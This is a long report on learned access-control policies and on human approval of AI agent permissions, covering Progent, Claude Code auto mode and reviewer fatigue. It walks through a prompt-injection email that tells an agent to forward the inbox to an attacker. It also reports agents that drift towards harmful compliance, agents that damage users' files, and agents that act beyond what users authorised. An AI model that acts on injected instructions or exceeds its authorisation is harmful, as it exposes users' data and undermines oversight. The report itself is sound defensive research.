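The policy eventually permits everything if there are no removals. Any steady rate of removal makes the error level off, but possibly at a level no hospital would accept. The three columns are hard to tell apart after five rounds, so a short trial would not show which one applies to an organisation.

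The final level depends on the ratio of c to g. To keep wrong permits at 1% when g is 0.5%, people would have to find about half of them in every round. If better learning reduced g to 0.1%, finding 10% would be enough. In this model, preventing errors therefore helps as much as finding them, and it may be easier because reviewers struggle to spot wrong permits.

Software can help reviewers find policy changes. *Machine Learning in Access Control* reports that P-DIFF, which reconstructs a policy's history from access logs, detected between 86% and 100% of policy changes in experiments, with an average precision of 89%. Someone still has to judge whether each change was wrong, so these figures don't estimate c. P-DIFF also has no change to detect when a wrong permit has been in the policy from the start.

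The model assumes that all requests are equally common and equally harmful, and that g and c are constant. In practice, wrong permits can lead to more of the same kind, as in the oncology example, so g may rise as e rises. Reviewers may find the obvious mistakes first, after which c would fall. But removing one bad rule can eliminate hundreds of wrong permits at once. The model also leaves out wrong denials, staff whose jobs change, and attackers who search for gaps.

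### Agents that learn from experience

Some AI agents save notes from finished tasks and consult them when a similar task comes up. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in such agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Although the notes all came from harmless tasks, every model carried out more harmful requests afterwards on all three safety tests. In a test with web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

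These tests measured what agents do, not what a security policy permits. But like a log that records only permits, the saved notes contain many examples of how to go ahead and none of when to stop. The researchers checked that longer prompts were not to blame by replacing the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, compared with 51% with notes from continuous learning.

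The rates rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting point. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, however, safety continued to decline, so the plateau may have been temporary. When agents also saved examples of refusals, they carried out fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent that drew general strategies from its past work. After three rounds, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Safety also declined gradually over 200 training steps in models that trained on tasks they generated themselves.

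Another example is a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. A system that sets permissions could make a similar mistake if it treated the absence of complaints as success. Broad permissions cause few complaints, so it would learn to grant them.

### When errors level off

Researchers have studied repeated learning most closely in generative models, which produce text or images. If each new model trains on the previous one's output, quality can degrade over successive generations, an effect known as model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappear from the output and the models' behaviour narrows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes this to accumulating errors from three sources: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect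 training.

Sampling error alone could affect a learned access policy. If one permitted request in 1,000 is an emergency override, a random sample of 1,000 permitted requests has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no overrides. A policy learned from that sample might refuse overrides, and the next log would then contain no permitted overrides to learn from.

Rare permits can also vanish in a single round. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested a method that ranks possible permit and deny rules and keeps only the top ones. With the two most common ways of ranking, it kept only one kind of rule in each of the 24 tests. Permits were much rarer than denials in these policies, so the resulting policy denied everything. This finding comes from access control. The researchers point out that such a policy can look plausible just because it seems strict.

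Fresh human data can prevent collapse, though researchers disagree about how much is needed. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data. The disagreement is over whether developers can prevent collapse by keeping the original human data and adding each generation's output to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that this keeps the error from growing without limit in linear regression, a simple statistical method. It also cites work arguing that this only delays collapse, and that each round may need new human data.

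*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that enough human data prevents collapse, but that more is needed than earlier work implied. Small fixed proportions of human data don't seem to be enough. *Context Collapse*, however, reports an argument that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training arrangements. Few developers would discard all their human data after one generation. Few organisations would discard every human access decision either, so the worst results for language models probably overstate the danger to policies.

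Keeping old data is less useful for access control than for language, however. A sentence written in 2015 is still good English, but a permission granted in 2015 may belong to someone who has since changed jobs. A policy that accumulates old decisions can preserve permits that are no longer correct, so it needs new decisions, or at least a check that the old ones still apply.

OLAPH and AGrail, described earlier, also improved as they learned, but OLAPH drew on new outside records of normal behaviour and AGrail on written rules. Relearning is much riskier when a system relies only on its own past decisions.

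### Passing a rule to other systems

A shared library of policies can spread bad rules as quickly as good ones. In AGENP, a device checks a policy from another device before adopting it. According to Bertino and colleagues, such checks should require that policies do not contradict each other, apply to situations that actually occur, are not redundant, and together cover every action that needs a decision.

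The rule that gave all 20 database administrators access to payroll backups could meet all four requirements, because none of them depends on whether the people responsible would approve. Bertino and colleagues suggest assessing risk as well, but they do not specify how a device should do it.

Copying can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one company publishes the database-administrator rule and four others adopt it. Their administrators begin restoring payroll databases, and their logs record the permits. A sixth company that compares the logs finds five organisations in agreement, but all five are relying on the same three grants at the first company. If the first company later corrects its rule, the other four keep using the old version unless the library keeps track of who copied it.

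Bertino and colleagues describe a design but don't measure how far a bad rule would spread. The closest measurements concern software tools for AI agents. Shao and colleagues gave agents tools from the internet that looked useful but contained malicious code, and the agents failed to reject them nearly 93% of the time. When agents wrote their own tools and reused them, the tools had potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. These figures don't apply directly to rules, because a tool can do damage by itself while a rule only lets someone else do it. But they suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to vet what they borrow.

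### Contaminated examples

An attacker who can influence the examples may be able to influence the policy. *WAPP* tested this by adding malicious requests to the traffic its firewall learned from, on the assumption that they had already got past existing defences. With clean data, the learned rule for a login field blocked all ten test attacks. It accepted 17% of them on average when 0.2% of the records were malicious, half at 0.5%, and all at 1%.

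The rule still accepted every legitimate value in a test of 15, so an administrator who judged the firewall by its false alarms would have thought it was working perfectly.

By contrast, the genetic-programming system described earlier tolerated far more wrong examples, because the correct ones outnumbered them. The unfiltered firewall accepts the kinds of input it has observed, so a few bad examples can widen its rule no matter how many good ones there are. A policy miner that must cover every logged permit has the same weakness.

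The researchers then added seven checks on the training data, such as whether the existing firewall had flagged a request and whether enough different sources had used a field. In a separate data set with about 10% malicious records, these checks reduced the share of attacks accepted from 35% to 9%, while an older method reduced it to 29%. About a third of the malicious records still got past the checks that remove individual records, but the limit on special characters reduced the harm they did. That limit also caused most of the wrong denials in the login and comment fields. The experiments used test applications with generated traffic, so the percentages could be quite different on a real website.

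Fixed limits offer some protection even if an attacker completely controls the learner. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati show that a correctly enforced list of prohibitions still blocks every request on it. The list does not change the rate of wrong permits for other requests. People can add prohibitions, but they make many mistakes when writing them, so each new one has to be checked against the access that other rules are meant to give.

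## Human approval of policy changes

When a system learns its policy, people can check more than prohibitions. They can approve the examples it learns from, the rules it produces, the fixed limits on those rules, or the changes from one version to the next.

### Examples, rules, limits or changes

Suppose a hospital's system relearns its policy every month from 60,000 new log entries. The system has 2,000 rules, of which about 12 change each month, and 20 fixed limits. Assume a person needs ten seconds to check a log entry, a minute for a rule, half an hour for a limit and five minutes for a change.

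| What people approve | Time needed | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 167 hours a month | Learning from mistaken or malicious entries | The system draws a bad rule from good entries |
| Rules | 33 hours a month | Rules that the reader recognises as wrong | Several rules combine in a way nobody noticed |
| Fixed limits | 10 hours, then occasional updates | Any access outside the limits | Wrong permits inside the limits |
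| Changes | 1 hour a month | New access that nobody has looked at | Old mistakes stay in the policy |

Checking examples would not have helped with the 20 database administrators, because all three grants in that log were correct and the mistake came from generalising them. Reading every rule gives the most direct control over the policy, but few hospitals could spare most of a working week for it every month. Fixed limits take little staff time by comparison, although a wrong limit can block a lot of legitimate access.

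Approving only the changes takes the least time because the reviewer accepts last month's policy as a starting point. If that policy already lets contractors open personnel files, that rule won't be among the changes. A hospital could therefore review the changes every month and the whole policy once a year.

An AI agent's policy may change several times during one task, so reviewing only the changes can still take too long. Software can reduce the work by sending a person only the changes that allow something new.

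### Progent's test for new access

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) describes a system that works this way. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact recipient or a text pattern. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority, and the software blocks any call that no rule matches. When it blocks a call, it usually returns an error message explaining why, so the agent can try something else.

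A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It doesn't see the call's result yet, so instructions hidden in the result can't influence that decision. If an update might be needed, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

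A constraint solver compares the proposal with the current policy. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. To test this, the solver searches each tool's possible arguments v for a case where

Φ_P′(v) ∧ ¬Φ_P(v)

Here Φ_P(v) is true if at least one allow rule in P matches v and no forbid rule does. If the solver proves that no such case exists for any tool, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If the solver finds one, the change needs approval.

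| Current rule for Slack messages | Proposed rule | New call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Only Alice | none | narrowing |
| Only Alice | Only Alice | none | narrowing |
| Only Alice | Anyone | message to Bob | expansion |
| Only Alice | Only Bob | message to Bob | expansion |
| Anyone except Eve | Anyone | message to Eve | expansion |

Replacing Alice with Bob counts as an expansion even though the agent can still message only one person. Deleting a forbid rule can also be an expansion, and a reviewer who looks only for new allow rules might miss it.

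Vatsa and colleagues used the same kind of search to compare a generated policy with a correct one. Progent compares each proposal with the policy already in force, so it doesn't need a correct policy. The solver can therefore determine only whether a proposal expands access, not whether the agent should have that access.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement". Between two approvals, the successive policies satisfy

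A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

so the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same but cannot grow. This holds even if an attacker completely controls what the language model proposes. It does depend on the software working as intended. Progent uses one program to enforce the rules and another to compare them, and both have to interpret each text pattern in the same way.

### An email task, step by step

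In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.

1. The agent finds the email, which asks it to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. The solver finds that this is an expansion, so it takes effect only after approval.
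2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is "alice". The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. This is a narrowing, so the software applies it without asking.
3. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails. One contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model recognises the attack, it leaves the policy alone. If the attack fools it, it proposes adding the tool for sending email, and the solver reports another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
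4. The agent itself falls for the instruction and tries to send the inbox to Eve. No rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the call and returns an error.
5. The agent posts the summary to the user's Slack account, as the user wanted.

The legitimate expansion in step 1 and the malicious one in step 3 both come from the text of an email. The solver treats them the same way, so the approver has to know that the user asked the agent to follow Alice's list and not the instructions in other messages.

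The order of events also helped. The approver in step 1 allowed Slack messages without a fixed recipient, because the agent hadn't yet looked up the user's name. If the agent had read the recent emails before that rule became narrower, a hidden instruction to send the inbox to Eve over Slack could have succeeded. Monotonic confinement prevents the policy from becoming more permissive without approval, but nothing guarantees that the language model will propose a useful restriction in time.

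### What the experiments measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the agents and wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many tasks as without protection.

These figures show that GPT-4o usually wrote policies that left out what the attackers needed, even though it had permission to expand them. In both tests, the software approved every expansion automatically, to represent a user who agrees to everything, so the figures don't measure how well the approval step works.

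The researchers also compared four approver settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | First policy | Later narrowings | Later expansions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | accepted | none | none | 2.5% |
| Refuse expansions | accepted | applied | refused | slightly below 1.0% |
| Approve expansions | accepted | applied | applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | reviewed | applied | reviewed | 0% |

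Most of the protection came from the first policy. Updates reduced the remaining attacks even when the software approved every update, presumably because narrowing the policy prevented more attacks than expanding it allowed. Refusing all expansions was slightly safer, but it can stop an agent from finishing its work. In the email task, the agent would find Alice's list but be unable to do anything on it.

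Human review let some expansions through but still stopped more attacks than refusing every expansion, probably because the reviewer also removed unsuitable rules from the first policy. But for the 0% result, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. A real reviewer may not know that an address is malicious, and how often people notice this doesn't depend on how well the solver works.

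Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. The other 94% were narrowings, a category that includes updates that changed nothing. The share of tasks that need the user's approval can be higher than 6%, because one task can involve several updates. If each task involves five updates and each update has an independent 6% chance of being an expansion, about 27% of tasks (1 − 0.94⁵) will need approval at least once. That is still far less work for the user than approving every tool call.

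The results held up fairly well with other models. When different models wrote the policies, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. The success rate also fell for two agents whose models already resisted most attacks, from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. All of these models and the attacks in the benchmarks are more than a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

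### Gaps in the guarantee

If the first policy allows every call, no later policy can expand it, so the agent can do anything without approval. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can produce a first policy that is too broad. Nobody reviews that policy by default, although a user can turn on a review. For an agent that handles payments, this review may matter more than all the later ones.

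Progent cannot prevent harm from calls that the policy rightly allows. Hidden text on a travel website might persuade an agent to book one hotel rather than another, and the policy would allow the call because booking hotels is the agent's job. The researchers excluded two such attacks from AgentDojo, arguing that an attacker who controls the website could change the hotel's description and mislead a human too. This is a reasonable limit for a permission system, but the 1.0% figure doesn't cover this kind of harm. Progent also doesn't check what an agent tells its user, so a false summary can still reach Slack.

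Monotonic confinement applies only between approvals, so a careless approver removes the guarantee. The researchers tried to exploit this by planting text that told the policy-writing model to allow all tools or to permit whatever the attack required. They also used a program that searches for effective attacks. Even when every expansion was approved, these attempts raised the attacks' success rate only slightly. GPT-4o evidently did not follow most of the planted instructions, but this protection depends on how the model responds, and a better prompt could defeat it.

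Organisations can guard against careless approvals with what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write by hand and which stay fixed during tasks. The software checks the generic policy first and consults the task's own policy only if no generic rule matches. For example, a company could forbid all payments above £1,000, and no approval during a task would override this.

The paper claims that the combined policy never allows more than the generic policy alone, or

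A(P_generic, P) ⊆ A(P_generic)

Under the paper's definitions, a task's policy can permit actions that the generic policy alone would block by default. Suppose the generic policy only allows reading the calendar, and the task's policy allows sending email to Bob. The generic policy has no rule about email, so the software follows the task's policy and permits the message. Generic rules always hold, whether they forbid or allow an action, so a later narrowing cannot take away access that a generic rule allows. An organisation that wants a fixed limit should write it as a prohibition and should grant generic permissions sparingly.

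Every check also depends on the agent's calls passing through Progent. Users can install it as a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code. But some agents have built-in tools that bypass the proxy, and Progent cannot protect those unless a developer adds it to the agent itself.

### Four requirements for a policy

The narrowing test compares a policy with its predecessor. Other checks look for defects in the policy itself, and an approver can run them before deciding. For each of the four requirements from Bertino and colleagues described earlier, a solver can search for violations:

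| Requirement | What the solver looks for | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A request that one rule permits and another forbids | Project members may edit a file, but trainees may not, and one member is a trainee |
| Relevance | A rule that no request can match in the current context | A rule about a ward that closed last year |
| Minimality | A rule whose removal would change no decision | Two rules both let pharmacists view prescriptions |
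| Completeness | A request that no rule covers | Nobody decided who may view records from a new clinic |

A policy with a defect in this sense can still work as intended. Cedar's to-do-list example fails the consistency test but works because the rule against interns overrides the general permission. Software can report such conflicts in advance, but someone has to decide which rule should take precedence. Bertino and colleagues suggest learning this from people's earlier decisions about conflicts, or writing another policy that sets the resolution strategy according to context.

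Redundant rules don't change any decision, but they can create a vulnerability when an administrator edits the policy. If two rules both allow pharmacists to view prescriptions, and the administrator tries to revoke that access by deleting one of them, pharmacists can still view prescriptions under the other. Redundant rules also make the policy harder to maintain.

Under default deny, requests that no rule covers are denied, so a gap in the policy exposes nothing. A generator that treats every gap as a defect could add a permit rule just to pass a completeness test. The approver should therefore ask for a decision on the missing cases rather than just fewer gaps.

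Bertino and colleagues add a requirement they call enforceability, which means the system must be able to carry out the policy where it applies. For example, a rule might let nurses open records only while they are on the ward. If the hospital's location data is an hour old, the enforcement point cannot apply that rule correctly, even if the rule is clear and consistent.

### Searching cloud policies for forbidden access

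Companies that rent storage and computing power from a cloud provider use policies to control which people and programs can reach them. These policies are often long, and a single wildcard can open a whole store of files. A solver can check them for specific dangers as well as for changes. Let Q be the set of requests that should never succeed, such as requests from outside the company to read customer records. The proposed policy passes if

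A(P′) ∩ Q = ∅

If the check fails, the solver returns a request that belongs to both sets, such as an outside account reading one customer's file. An administrator can usually understand this example faster than the rule that allows it.

The solver's result covers every possible request, but only for the policies it checked. An older policy could still give the outside account access even if the new one passes, so the solver has to check all the policies that apply to a request together.

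### Replay, trial running and rollback

A solver can show that a new policy allows something new, but not how often anyone will use it. To get a better idea of that, the software can run the old and new policies on a log of past requests and list those on which they disagree. Suppose a hospital replays 200,000 requests, and the new policy would have refused 300 that the old one allowed and allowed 40 that the old one refused. A reviewer can look at all 340, beginning with the 40, because no user would complain if those were allowed by mistake.

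The software should use the attributes each person had at the time of each request. In the earlier example of the nurse practitioner who moved to oncology, the system wrote a bad rule because it combined her old requests with her new department.

Replay can also help estimate what share of the policy's existing permits are wrong. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen permits and finds none wrong, the true rate is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). This estimate holds only for requests like those in the log, and an attacker will look for requests that nobody has made before.

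In a trial run, the new policy evaluates live requests while the old policy still makes the decisions, much as Nobi and colleagues suggested for their neural network. A trial reveals disagreements between the two policies and practical problems, such as a missing department in a new employee's record. It has to run long enough to include rare tasks, but a change that closes a known gap shouldn't wait for a trial, because the gap would stay open in the meantime.

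Trials are less informative for AI agents than for people. When Progent blocks a call, the agent receives an error and may try another tool. In a trial, nothing blocks the call, so the agent never tries the alternative. The trial can show which calls the new policy would block, but not what the agent would do next, such as whether it would find a harmful call that the policy allows.

If a policy fails after adoption, an administrator can roll back to the previous version. This quickly restores access that people wrongly lost, but it does much less when the policy wrongly granted access, because anyone who read a record still knows what was in it. The log should therefore identify the policy version behind each decision, so that the hospital can find every record the faulty version exposed. The hospital can also exclude that version's decisions from the next round of learning, where they could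 bring the bad rule back.

Rolling back a policy can expand access. If version 8 removed contractors' access and version 9 contains an unrelated mistake, returning to version 7 lets the contractors back in. An administrator under pressure could easily miss this, so the software should run the narrowing test on rollbacks too.

### Small suggestions

The checks produce better evidence, but the approver still has to understand it. *User-controllable learning of security and privacy policies* (2008) recommends making each change small and easy to read. It criticises learning systems that act as a "black box" and take over the whole policy. It proposes instead that the user and the software edit the same readable policy. The user gives feedback on decisions, and the software suggests small improvements for the user to accept or reject. The user can also change the policy by hand.

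The software finds its suggestions by neighbourhood search, which tries policies that differ slightly from the current one. Suppose Maya uses an app that shares her location, and her policy lets colleagues see it on weekdays from 9:00 to 17:00. She reviews 20 decisions and marks 14 as right. Of the six mistakes, four are refusals between 17:00 and 17:30, one is a refusal at 18:30, and one is a disclosure during lunch. Extending the hours to 17:30 would make 18 of the 20 decisions right. Extending them to 19:00 would fix all five refusals, but if it also revealed her location on two evenings when she wanted privacy, only 17 would be right. The software would suggest 17:30, and Maya could judge that change in a few seconds.

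The researchers tested the method on data from a real friend-finding application. The policies that users first wrote were 60% accurate on average, and the method raised accuracy to as much as 90%. Because 90% is a best result rather than an average, the typical improvement may be smaller than 30 points. Location sharing suits the method unusually well, because users are deciding about their own data and know the right answer. A hospital administrator often doesn't know whether a nurse needed a particular record.

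A small edit can have a large effect, however. Removing "for their team" from the handbook rule about managers deletes three words and adds 78,000 combinations of manager and record. The software should therefore show how many requests a suggestion affects as well as how much text it changes. Small expansions can also add up. If Maya accepts an extra half-hour every month, after a year her colleagues will be able to see her location until 23:00. This would be obvious if she compared the current policy with her original one rather than with last month's.

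The 2008 method improves a policy that the user already has. *User-Controllable Learning of Security and Privacy Policies*, a summary of the wider project, describes how software can provide a starting policy by grouping people with similar preferences and creating a "persona" for each group, a ready-made policy meant to be easy to understand. It reports that both techniques can make location-sharing policies more accurate and reduce the work for users. Someone who picks the wrong persona will have to make more corrections, but choosing from a few descriptions is easier than writing rules from scratch.

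### Plain-language summaries

LANTERN, the mining system that Kumar and colleagues published in March 2026, leaves the rules as they are and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain them to managers. The model is instructed to avoid technical terms. Managers can then check the explanations against what they intended and ask for corrections.

The model also receives the organisation's list of attributes and statistics on how much each rule covers. For each rule, it writes a one-sentence summary, a longer explanation, examples of affected users, and notes on security and compliance. LANTERN adapts this output for different readers, giving auditors detailed documentation, administrators practical guidance, and the people who approve the policy a concise summary. The summary saves approvers time, but it also gives them the least detail, even though their decision puts the rule into force.

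The instructions for these summaries create another risk because they call for a professional, authoritative tone and an explanation of the business reasons behind the rules. A mined rule may have no such reason. If the algorithm wrongly lets all 20 database administrators restore the payroll database, the model might explain that this helps the company recover quickly from a failure. A manager could find this sensible and approve the rule for a reason that nobody in the company ever had. The summary would be safer if it gave the number of people who had the permission in the log and the number who would gain it, in this case three and 17.

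The manager also approves a rule by reading the model's summary of it, while the enforcement point applies the rule itself. If the summary leaves out a condition, the manager may reject a good rule, and if it adds a condition that the rule lacks, the manager may approve a bad one. Ordinary software can calculate directly from the rule who would gain access, so a list of those people should appear next to the summary. Habib and colleagues' method of comparing a rule with an English sentence could also help, although it missed some errors in their tests.

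Bertino and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the decision to change. In one of their examples, a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of $40,000 but would have accepted one with $45,000. For access control, an explanation might be "You cannot open this record because you work in oncology. If you worked in cardiology, you could." An approver who reads this may notice that the rule ignores whether the nurse is treating the patient. Bertino and colleagues also want systems to explain which examples led to a rule, which would let the manager see that the payroll rule is based on three grants.

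### Devices that cannot wait for approval

Some systems have to act when nobody is available to give approval. Bertino and colleagues describe a scale of autonomy for unmanned systems that runs from 0, where a person controls the machine remotely, to 10, where it works with almost no human interaction. At level 6, an operator may still set goals and approve decisions. Above level 6, and wherever communication is unreliable, people have to give most of their approval in advance.

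Calo and colleagues complained in 2018 that administrators must revoke access by hand. A narrowing test like Progent's would address this without giving devices much freedom, because revoking access always narrows a policy. A drone that has lost contact with headquarters could safely withdraw a partner's access by itself, though a mistaken withdrawal could leave the partner without information it needs.

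Granting access is harder. In *How to prevent Skynet from forming*, also from 2018, Calo and colleagues treat the danger from military devices that set their own policies as a problem of managing what people let each device decide. The drone could save its proposed expansions of access until someone can review them, or officers could approve certain expansions before the mission, such as letting any partner's medic view video of a casualty. Without that advance approval, a drone that is out of contact has to refuse the medic's request.

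## How well people review permissions

Whether officers approve a drone's permissions before a mission or a user approves an agent's commands one at a time, the review works only if people refuse the bad ones. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Claude Code, which until recently asked developers for permission before most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. People who answer the same kind of question dozens of times a day stop reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue.

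### What a low rejection rate can mean

A 3% rejection rate doesn't prove that people review badly, since most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. Let d be the share of requests that a careful user would refuse, c the share of those that users really do refuse, and r the share of harmless requests they refuse. Then

rejection rate = d · c + (1 − d) · r

Users who refuse about 3% of requests may be reviewing perfectly, or they may be missing nine out of ten bad requests. If 3% of requests are bad, users could be refusing exactly those. If 1% are bad, they could be refusing a tenth of those and 2.9% of the harmless ones.

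Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands without asking, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with, for example, "python". It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so a rule for "python" permits almost anything, much like the wildcard in AgentGuardian's file rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts.

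People review permissions poorly partly because of the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

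### A test with planted commands

Measuring how many bad requests people miss requires planting some. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier built on a language model decides instead of the user.

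| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little as a second check. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands hardest for auto mode were also hard for people.

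Testers caught about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

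Anthropic sells the product, and the results support a change it was making to it. The testers were also not working in their own codebases, so they had little to lose, which probably affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that over-reliance on automated advice was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. But even if developers caught three times as many of the commands when working in their own code, they would catch about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

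Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless requests in this experiment. This is a more serious gap, because a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those working on production systems may have preferred manual approval, so riskier work could explain part of the difference.

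### What developers say they do

Many working developers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. Most said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

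People who are careful in other ways can still approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Reviewing code doesn't reveal everything an agent did. For example, an agent may read a password file without leaving any trace of it in the code.

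Warning people about the dangers may not do much to make them review permissions more carefully. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about four of the seven types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check. These findings are self-reported correlations, so they don't establish what would make developers more careful.

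Careless approvals do extra damage if a system learns from them. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with its user. In one test, a simulated user approved 95% of requests, so the system stopped asking for approval of low-risk plans but still checked in when there were warning signs, such as security-sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may come from tiredness or a deadline. If people approve permission prompts without paying attention, a system that makes this mistake could also remove plan reviews, which people seem to take more seriously.

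### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's response to approval fatigue. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it combines rules with a learned classifier:

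1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read or search. The user's own permission rules apply too, except for allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, which the software sets aside.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, since developers can review them in the project's recorded history.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A quick filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case and makes the final decision.

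People write the classifier's instructions in ordinary language, listing which servers and storage to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The classifier has more than 20 default blocking rules, including one on changes to the agent's own permission settings. It then has to interpret these rules for a particular command. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't argue for its own action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly.

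When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to asking the user. Anthropic later added hard denials for actions the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Organisations can add their own hard denials.

The two stages make different errors:

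| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the wrong denials but more than doubles the wrong permits. Anthropic in effect chose a ratio between the two errors, as the designer of a policy miner does by setting α and β.

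The 17% is about nine of 52 cases in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that auto mode missed far more when tasks were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised.

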